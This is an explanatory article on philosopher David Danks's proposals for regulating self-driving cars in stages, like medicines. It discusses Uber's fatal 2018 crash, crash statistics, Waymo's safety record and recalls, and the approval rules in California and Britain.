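# David Danks on the ethics and governance of self-driving cars

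## David Danks, Pittsburgh and how self-driving cars work

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, assesses its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person directing each one. David Danks is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who has written about how governments should regulate such cars and what their designers have to decide. He and the philosopher Alex John London proposed that regulators approve these cars in stages, as they approve medicines.

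Danks worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when self-driving cars arrived there. He held a chair in philosophy and psychology and headed the philosophy department, according to his profile at CNAS, a Washington think tank. He then moved to the University of California, San Diego, and in January 2026 to the University of Virginia. Besides the ethics of AI, he works on algorithms that find causes in data and on how people reason about causes, according to *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* (2025), published by the Jefferson Scholars Foundation, which funds his Virginia chair. His speaker profile for the 2026 Tom Tom Festival also lists him as one of the first members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president.

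His main texts that deal with self-driving cars, in whole or in part, are these:

- January 2017: *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, an essay for The Conversation
- 2017, with London: *Regulating autonomous systems*, in the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems
- 2017, with London: *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, a conference paper
- February 2018, with London: *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, a conference paper
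- 2018: an interview with the technology news site GeekWire
- 2019, with Timothy Geary: *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles*, a conference paper
- April 2026: the University of Virginia's *Q&A* on responsibility for AI mistakes

Self-driving cars take up only a small part of the 2026 interview. Danks asks who is liable when a privately owned car crashes while its owner is somewhere else, and he expects an answer to take five to ten years.

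### Pittsburgh as a testing ground

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016. Liz Reid, a local radio reporter, took one of the first rides and described it for WHYY's *Would you buy a car that might be programmed to kill you?* Fourteen cars stood outside Uber's offices with sensors and cameras on their roofs. Two employees sat in the front of hers, ready to take over. The car drove timidly, and when it came up behind someone parallel parking, it waited even though it had room to change lanes and go round. Other reporters' cars waited at four-way junctions while human drivers rolled past the stop signs.

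There were few rules. Federal regulators had just issued a 15-point safety checklist, but it was only guidance. Pennsylvania also relied on guidance for testers until a state law, Act 130, took effect, according to *Current Certificate Holders*, a list from the state transportation department (PennDOT). "Right now, there is very little regulation," Danks told GeekWire in 2018. He added that Uber had not even disclosed the factors its cars used to choose what to do, because nobody required it to.

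In his 2017 essay, Danks called self-driving cars "ubiquitous" in the Pittsburgh neighbourhoods where he lived. He told GeekWire that even an ordinary drive raises ethical questions, and gave the example of Pittsburgh traffic, which he said often moves much faster than the speed limit. A designer has to decide whether the car obeys the limit or keeps closer to the speed of the cars around it. Danks also used Pittsburgh and London to explain how a car trained on data from one place can make mistakes in another.

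In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the company stopped testing in Pittsburgh and other cities, as NOVA's *The Self-Driving Uber Crash* reported. Uber later put cars back on Pittsburgh's roads, then agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022. That year Pennsylvania legalised the commercial operation of "highly automated vehicles". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explained that under the law a company needs a certificate of compliance to test in a given place.

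Waymo, which began as a Google project, was the next large company to arrive. When it announced its Pittsburgh plans in December 2025, no company was running driverless cars in Pennsylvania, a state spokesperson said in Axios' *Waymo eyes driverless taxi rollout in Pittsburgh* (2025). Waymo already offered rides in five other markets, including Phoenix and San Francisco, according to TribLive, a local news site. In Pittsburgh, it started with people driving the cars. By March 2026 it had clearance to test them in autonomous mode with a specialist at the wheel, though Axios' *Waymo expands robotaxi push in Pittsburgh* (2026) reported that they were still in manual mode. In September, ten years after Uber's launch, Pittsburgh still had no driverless taxis. Waymo hoped to open a commercial service soon but did not yet have state permission to take the person out of the driver's seat, according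 to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026).

### Automated and autonomous

Cruise control helps distinguish automated systems from autonomous ones. Traditional cruise control holds a fixed speed, and the driver must keep judging whether a fixed speed suits the road and traffic. Dynamic cruise control can change the car's speed without the driver's help, but London and Danks point out that the driver must still judge when to switch it on and keep watching as conditions change. Both systems are automated because they repeat a set function in conditions that a person has checked.

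An autonomous car also has to do the checking. London and Danks use the term "context of operation" for the kind of situation a vehicle is in, such as a school zone, a detour or heavy rain. The car must first work out which context it is in and then choose behaviour that fits. In an example from Reid's ride, a stationary car ahead may be parking or waiting at a red light. A driver goes round a parking car and queues behind a waiting one, and usually tells them apart without noticing the decision.

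People do not always distinguish between the two words. Danks's 2017 essay describes a 2016 death as the first "involving an autonomous vehicle", but the vehicle was a Tesla on Autopilot, which left the driver responsible for watching the road. Judged by who checks the context, Autopilot was closer to dynamic cruise control than to Uber's cars.

### How a self-driving car senses and plans

After the Arizona crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined Uber's 2018 system in detail. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers a modified Volvo XC90 that drove itself only on routes Uber had already mapped. Designs vary, and newer cars may combine several of the steps below into one learned model, but the steps are a good guide to what any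 self-driving car must do.

Self-driving starts with sensing. A lidar unit on the Volvo's roof measured distances in every direction, out to more than 100 metres, by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Eight radars also measured distances, using radio waves, and reached 180 metres in a narrow beam. Eleven cameras helped detect objects, and the forward camera also read signs and traffic lights. The car checked its position by matching what it sensed against the stored map.

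The software then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The next step, prediction, depended on this class. The software gave most objects a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. But whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using those earlier positions. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and observed their speed, it could predict that they would cross.

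With predictions in hand, a car has to compare the paths open to it. Danks described the general method to GeekWire: the designer supplies a function, and the planning software looks for the action that scores best on it. This value function is a numerical weighting of outcomes such as collision, delay or lawbreaking. In a simple version, each path has a cost, and the car takes the cheapest:

cost = (a × collision risk) + (b × delay) + (c × lawbreaking)

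The designer has to choose the weights a, b and c, even if they never think of the choice as an ethical one. In Danks's speeding example, traffic is doing 45 mph in a 25 mph zone, and he puts the safest speed at about 40. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the collision risk is 3 units at 25 mph and 1 unit at 40, and that driving at 40 counts as 1 unit of lawbreaking. Leaving delay aside, the total penalty is 3a at 25 mph and a + c at 40, so the car will speed whenever c is less than twice a.

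Real planners must also handle uncertainty about their surroundings. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, a paper on the ethics of self-driving cars, starts from a mathematical model for this, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the car cannot observe the true state of the road directly, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and picks the action with the best expected value.

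Finally the car acts, by steering, accelerating or braking. Uber's software generally made gentle changes but had a separate procedure for emergencies, which Uber defined as situations requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

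### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018 Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One of Uber's Volvos was approaching at about 45 mph in autonomous mode, with a single operator in the driver's seat. It struck and killed her. The NTSB used the car's own data to reconstruct what the software had made of her:

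| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
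| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. Simple arithmetic suggests that, within Uber's own limits on braking, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres. The software failed at classification and prediction. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it lost its record of her movement, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road.

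At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the one-second delay began, with no warning to the operator. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, so at 0.2 seconds it sounded its alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

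The NTSB nevertheless listed the human operator's inattention first in its finding of probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They traced much of her inattention to Uber. The company had not guarded against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and it rarely checked how its operators behaved, although it had recordings of them. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and its system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during self-driving tests. The other contributing factors were weak oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk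 while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and its findings concern an experimental system that everyone involved expected to make mistakes.

Uber afterwards changed the software so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. It also put a second operator back in the car. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test and to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. It also said experts should review each application before the state grants a permit.

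The crash prompted some of Danks's public commentary on self-driving cars, but he had already published his case for stricter approval. He and London had presented it at a conference in New Orleans six weeks before the crash.

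## Approving self-driving cars in stages, as medicines are

Regulators test ordinary cars, and examiners separately test the people who drive them. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver. London and Danks argued in 2017 and 2018 that neither test can show that such a car is safe, and they proposed a system modelled on the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines.

### Why the existing tests do not fit

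Vehicle regulation relies on performance standards, which are pass-or-fail tests of a specific function under specified conditions, such as braking distance on a dry road. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation suggested developing new such standards for self-driving cars. London and Danks objected that nobody can write a performance standard without knowing the context in which the system will operate. The rest of the car largely determines that context in advance for an engine module, and the driver determines it for cruise control. A self-driving car has to identify the context itself, often on roads where nobody could have listed the possibilities beforehand, so the person writing the test does not know which conditions to specify. London and Danks doubted that a performance standard for recognising contexts was even possible.

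A driving test assesses judgement indirectly. The examiner watches a learner on a simple course and assumes that someone who copes with it, and knows the rules, has the human abilities needed on other roads. An examiner can't assume the same of software. Uber's car could follow a lane and read traffic lights, but it made mistakes about Elaine Herzberg that someone who had passed a driving test would be very unlikely to make.

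London and Danks listed seven sources of uncertainty about any particular car. They come down to four questions:

- Can anyone list the situations the car will meet, or is the list open-ended?
- Can the car tell those situations apart? Its sensors have to pick up the right clues in all conditions, and the clues have to remain reliable when traffic changes or the car moves somewhere new.
- When the car has recognised a situation correctly, how reliably does it behave as it should?
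- When it has misread a situation, how quickly and safely can it recover?

They objected that a performance standard presupposes good answers to all of these questions, when many had no answer yet. They did not think the questions were unanswerable.

### What the regulator would approve

London and Danks saw similar uncertainty in medicine. Patients and their circumstances vary too much for anyone to know exactly when a new drug works, or every factor that affects it. The FDA therefore requires tests in stages, approves a drug for particular conditions and monitors it afterwards.

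London and Danks would have a regulator approve the "AV ensemble", which consists of the hardware, the software, and the developers' assumptions about the environments the vehicle will drive in, how much variation it must handle there, and what it should do in each context. Identical trucks with different routes can therefore count as different ensembles. London and Danks included the assumptions because a car with sound sensors and software can still be dangerous if its owner uses it outside its limits, or if its developers misjudged the conditions it would have to handle.

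Testing would begin in simulation and on closed sites. Developers would vary the conditions systematically to find where the car starts to fail, and would look for contexts they had missed, since even a vehicle with a fixed route will sometimes meet a closed road. They would use the results to build a model that predicts which changes in conditions would make the car unreliable. The regulator would get detailed information about every part of the ensemble, including the assumptions, before the car goes onto public roads.

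The next phase, transitional testing, takes place on real roads under close monitoring. Testers start in easy conditions, move step by step to harder ones, and plan the tests so that the car meets the contexts they want to examine. London and Danks contrasted this with putting a car on public roads and recording what happens. Testers would also estimate how often the car meets something the developers' model did not predict, because such surprises are likely to accompany failures. The phase ends when the developer believes the car can operate independently in its intended setting and the regulator agrees.

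Confirmatory testing then measures how reliable the car is in uncontrolled conditions. Trained engineers supervise at first, log each intervention and trace its cause. If they change the car to fix a problem, the car may have to repeat some earlier tests. London and Danks likened this phase to the years after a drug's approval, when doctors prescribe it and the manufacturer keeps reporting on its effects. The analogy is loose here, because drug companies normally run large controlled trials before doctors can prescribe a drug widely, and nothing in the car proposal quite corresponds to a control group.

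The two authors had used medical terms more directly a year earlier. According to a Carnegie Mellon news article, *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue* (Rea, 2017), they called simulation "pre-clinical trials" and the first road tests "in-human" studies, with trained "co-pilots" in the cars. Permits with monitoring would follow, and the restrictions would ease as the cars met their performance goals.

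All this requires a regulator with more power than US vehicle agencies had. The regulator could keep a car off the market until the developer had shown it to be safe and reliable, monitor it after approval, and order changes. It could also compel developers to hand over all their data on an ensemble, from design to testing, but would have to keep trade secrets confidential. It would set safety benchmarks for each context, with public involvement. London and Danks suggested that the first benchmarks might be hours of driving without human intervention, or a tolerable accident rate. They did not object to using crash rates, provided that each rate was tied to a context.

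### The case for counting miles

A simpler way to judge self-driving cars is to let them drive and count their crashes, without first listing the contexts. A planned test can only examine the situations its planners chose, but over enough miles on ordinary roads, the record will include failures that no test designer thought of. The crash count also directly measures what the public most wants to know.

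People who favour this approach add that delay leads to avoidable deaths. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes an email in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a journalist that about half a million people a year would be saved if every car had Autopilot. Autopilot was not a driverless system, so his figure is a poor guide here, but others have made the argument more carefully. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

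How much a record proves depends on how long it is. Suppose a car has a small chance r of causing some event, such as a death, in each mile. The chance of no events in N miles is about e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so after N clean miles one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than

r = 3 / N

For two million clean miles, the limit is 1.5 events per million miles, or 150 per 100 million. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, according to Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. A car with two million clean miles could still have a death rate nearly 140 times the human rate. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 98% chance of driving two million miles without a death.

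The same calculation gives the number of clean miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a car is no worse than the human average:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Two million miles without a crash is thus some evidence about crashes but almost none about deaths. These distances are also minimums, because they assume no failures and real cars will have some. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers with a 20% margin of error. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 400 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving alone, and they called for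 regulations that can change with the technology.

London and Danks had a separate objection, which more miles would not necessarily remove. They called a claim of two million accident-free miles "relatively uninformative" because it leaves out where the car drove. A car driven only on wide, dry suburban roads can build up a good record without ever meeting a detour in the rain. Even a varied record can include too few miles in important settings. If one mile in a thousand runs through a school zone, two million accident-free miles include only 2,000 in school zones, and by the same formula the car could still crash there as often as once every 670 miles. London and Danks accepted that a car will meet many contexts over so long a distance, but they wanted testers to make sure that it met the important ones.

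### Waymo's crash record

When London and Danks wrote, hardly any real-world data existed to test either side. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in five areas. The company compared them with human drivers and found 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
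| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file under federal rules. For the human benchmark, Waymo used police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figures, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 74%. Waymo also found an 82% reduction in crashes that set off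 an airbag, a comparison that did not use the correction.

The benchmark includes all human drivers on those roads, even drunk and tired ones, so it does not show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo acknowledges that it could not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. It also acknowledges that none of its areas gets much snow and that its figures pool years of software versions, so they do not isolate the version now on the road. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on previously mapped urban roads.

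The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion after examining crash reports from 2021 to 2024, covering about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. In San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis shows its largest reduction in injury crashes, the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35%. The size of Waymo's advantage in a city therefore depends a good deal on which crashes researchers count and how they make the comparison.

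These results resolve the statistical objection for injuries, but not yet for deaths. Waymo has far more miles than it needs to show that its cars hurt people less often than average drivers do where they operate. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation above, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo publishes no separate death rate because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

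Waymo's data only partly address London and Danks's objection about where the miles were driven. Waymo matches its human benchmark to the places it drives, which is necessary because, as the table shows, the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. The benefit varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they were in 15. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 crashes against an expected 169. There are no separate figures for school zones or detours, and the results provide little evidence about cities with snow.

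Before release, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a car is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Waymo later checks that judgement against the crash record, which is close to the order London and Danks proposed.

The case for counting miles also depends on information that companies can withhold. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, but could not work out its crash rate. IIHS concluded that the present data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. A regulator with the power to compel disclosure could obtain the missing data.

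### Delay, consent and politics

London and Danks conceded that their system would probably slow development, but replied that societies often accept such delays, as they do with medicines, when a bad product can injure people and buyers cannot judge it for themselves. Customers eventually abandon unreliable products, which is enough for phones, but an unreliable car can kill someone before that happens. London and Danks also thought strict approval would help good developers, because cheap and unsafe cars could turn the public against the whole industry. They judged that the benefits would likely outweigh the delay.

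They gave no estimate, but Waymo's figures now allow a rough one. Each million miles driven by Waymo's cars instead of average drivers prevents about three injury crashes. Waymo has described a fleet driving over four million miles a week, so delaying a fleet of that size for a year would lead to around 650 more injury crashes. That harm is serious, but it comes from delaying a car that turned out to be very good, and a regulator has to decide before anyone knows how good the car is. Delaying a dangerous car for a year would prevent injuries. The argument against delay is strongest for a company with a long public record that wants to expand on similar roads, and weakest for a newcomer. Staged approval can treat the two differently if the regulator lets good evidence shorten the later stages.

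Unlike patients in a drug trial, who agree to take part, pedestrians and other drivers do not agree to share the road with a test car. London and Danks called this lack of consent a legitimate ethical concern and said their proposal only "somewhat mitigates" it. Some learning has to happen on real roads because no laboratory can reproduce every context. They thought the best response was to admit that this is an experiment on the public and to give a regulator the power to adjust or stop it. That protects people without giving them a say. The public consultation they wanted when the regulator sets its benchmarks might give people some say, but it is not individual consent. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology makes a related point against Musk, that a good average leaves open who bears the risks and who gets the benefits.

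London and Danks had less to say about politics. They expected resistance, because the benefits of a new regulator would be spread thinly across the public while the burden would fall on a few developers. They recognised the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The agency they proposed might be especially prone to capture, because it would work closely with developers, keep their secrets and pass useful information between them. They offered no safeguard against capture and no plan for getting the agency created. They presented the proposal as an account of what regulation ought to look like, for others to debate.

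### California's permits and Britain's Act

California has come fairly close to the proposal, though its existing Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) runs the system instead of a new agency. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For light vehicles, each testing phase takes at least 50,000 miles. The driving must cover the whole "operational design domain", the conditions the vehicle is meant for, and the company must certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside them. In effect, the permit covers something like an AV ensemble, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an amended permit for certain changes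 to where, when or how the cars operate.

Meeting the mileage requirement proves little about safety by itself. Even 100,000 miles without an injury crash would not rule out a rate of 30 per million miles, eight times the human benchmark in Waymo's analysis. Approval therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which companies must now submit and the DMV may ask outside experts to review. For nearly a decade NHTSA had only encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, and many were little more than high-level descriptions, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state can also restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, or suspend its permit, and it now collects mileage as well as crash reports.

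California still requires less than London and Danks called for. A company submits a description of its safety case and the supporting evidence, and the DMV can request more, but the company does not have to submit all its data from every stage of development. The DMV must be satisfied that a car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. The political response has been much as London and Danks predicted, except that developers are not the only opponents. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a labour union, have promised legal action and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn or block the rules.

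Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also combines approval with later monitoring. A vehicle must pass technical checks and then be authorised to drive itself. After that, a regulator can monitor its safety data and enforce the rules. In the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposed that self-driving cars should be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than the average human driving in Waymo's benchmark, so a crash record like Waymo's would not by itself show that a car meets it. The government decided against an even stricter standard, partly because it expected one to delay the safety benefits.

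To judge whether a car is careful and competent, British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. They look, for example, at how well the car anticipates hazards and deals with other road users. London and Danks's criticism of driving tests applies here, because a car that behaves well in front of an examiner may still fail in a context the examiner never saw. The government wants to align with a draft United Nations regulation that would partly meet this criticism by also requiring a safety case and an evaluation of the manufacturer's test methods. The British system has not yet been tested in practice. Permits for automated passenger services have been available since May 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* records, but CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for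 automated vehicles* puts full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027.

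## What happens when the car, its software or its location changes

A regulator approves a self-driving car as it is on the day of the decision. The company then keeps rewriting the software, entering new cities and trying new kinds of road. London and Danks proposed a rule that any change to the AV ensemble requires a new safety evaluation. The ensemble includes the developers' assumptions about where the car will drive, so the rule can apply even when the hardware and code haven't changed.

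### The delivery truck

London and Danks explained the rule with a delivery truck. At first it carries packages along controlled roads from an airport or freight terminal to a few smaller depots. Its developers can list the routes, traffic and obstacles they expect, and test the truck on them. Then they start sending the same truck to any address in a city, where it will meet more kinds of situation and more variety within each kind. A residential street might have double-parked vans one day and children playing the next. The depot tests provide little evidence about such streets, so London and Danks treated the truck as part of a new ensemble. A firm with an ordinary truck could make the same switch without new approval of the vehicle, because the driver supplies the extra judgement.

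London and Danks see two ways to prepare the depot truck for a closed road. Its developers can make it able to reach the depot by any route, or they can narrow the conditions in which it may run.

### Pittsburgh habits and British roads

Danks and London had already examined what can go wrong when a car's location changes. Their 2017 paper, *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, uses "bias" neutrally, for any deviation from a standard. They imagined a car intended for the whole United States but trained mostly on data from Pittsburgh. It might learn local customs instead of patterns that hold across the country. If drivers in one city habitually let the first oncoming car turn left when the light changes, a car trained there could come to expect that everywhere. This is training data bias, because the data do not represent the conditions the car was meant for. The same car might show no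 bias if it were judged only by Pittsburgh's traffic.

A self-driving car intended for the United States would drive badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. Danks and London called this transfer context bias, because the developers never meant the car for British roads. They admitted that the line between this and training data bias is a fine one, since the same failure would arguably count as training data bias if the developers had intended the car for the whole world.

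Their paper lists remedies without assigning one to each label, but different remedies suit the two cases. Developers who promised a car for the whole country should collect wider data, or adjust the algorithm to offset a skew they know about. A car that works as intended in the United States needs no repair, so the simplest remedy is to keep it out of Britain. If its developers want to sell it there, they have to redesign it, and Britain becomes part of its intended area. Waymo is close to this position. According to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, it was laying the groundwork for services in more than 20 further cities, including London and Tokyo, where people drive on the left.

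The label depends on the intended area, so a company could escape blame by redefining that area after a failure. A regulator that already has the developers' assumptions on file can prevent this. Danks and London also noted that developers often keep their training data private, so people who see only the finished car may not notice a skew.

### Learning, updates and expansion

A self-driving car could learn from its own driving, receive a fleet-wide update from the company, or start operating in a new place. Learning on the road would be the hardest of these changes to regulate under London and Danks's rule, because each car would gradually become its own ensemble and an evaluation could be out of date within days.

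Waymo's robotaxis change mainly through software updates and expansion. Its recall reports trace faults to dated software releases and describe the fleet as receiving the latest one. None describes a car that alters its own driving between releases. Waymo has expanded rapidly and operates in 15 US cities. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes a process for new places that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California's freeways without paying passengers.

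### Waymo's recalls

A recall of a robotaxi seldom involves a trip to a garage. The company reports a safety defect to NHTSA and usually corrects it with new software or new limits on where the cars may go. Waymo made at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026:

| Decided | What went wrong | How it came to light | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Cars hit gates and chains | Waymo's internal reviews; NHTSA also investigated | Software update, finished in December 2024 |
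| December 2025 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | Waymo's monitoring; cameras on buses also recorded violations | Software update, finished in November 2025 |
| April 2026 | A car slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | A single incident | Weather and map restrictions, the same day |
| June 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Waymo's safety committee reviewed 13 entries | Pauses in freeway driving, then a software update |
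| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents in six weeks | No freeway driving; no permanent fix by 30 November |
| November 2026 | A car did not respond properly to an officer directing traffic | A collision | Software update, finished on 6 November |

The school bus fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had long programmed the cars not to block buses, and this had caused no known trouble. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the release the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Its engineers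 identified the cause in October, and the company finished installing a fix on 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The fix did not end the problem. Waymo believed its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Cameras on the buses captured the violations (Education Week, 2026). By mid-January the district had counted 24. Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).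 Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

This case supports London and Danks's view that the regulator should look at the whole ensemble. Engineers changed the prediction software, and the fault appeared in a feature they had not changed. Testing prediction alone could easily have missed it. London and Danks also wanted developers to recreate a range of situations, including past failures, after each change. Tests with stopped school buses might have caught both the original fault and the weakness of the fix, but only if they reproduced the moment when the software classified the car as being in the way.

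### The freeway ban

Waymo had trouble on freeways after an expansion. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company stopped freeway driving again, began installing an update on 16 June and started to return to freeways nine days later.

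Despite the update, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that another car tried to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic the next day, and that video of it spread online. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The recall that followed covered 4,488 vehicles, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car had crashed.

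None of this was transfer context bias, because Waymo had intended its cars for freeways. Training data may have contributed, but badly chosen priorities could also explain some of the entries. Under London and Danks's rule, the move onto freeways required evidence about freeway construction zones in particular, and the June update required more. Waymo had years of freeway driving experience, but it evidently did not prepare the cars for every kind of closure.

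California's response is close to what London and Danks proposed, because the DMV withdrew permission for one context and let Waymo keep operating on city streets. Waymo can also keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The ban will last until the company shows the DMV that its corrections work.

### The case for quick updates

Strict review of updates could cause harm by keeping known faults on the road for longer. Waymo can correct a fault in every car it owns within weeks, but a regulator that insisted on full re-approval would delay the fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with barriers such as gates and chains. By the time the company decided on a formal recall, its improved software had been running across the fleet for four months. In the school bus case, Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate,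 a three-month review of the fix would have allowed about 22 more, assuming the fix worked.

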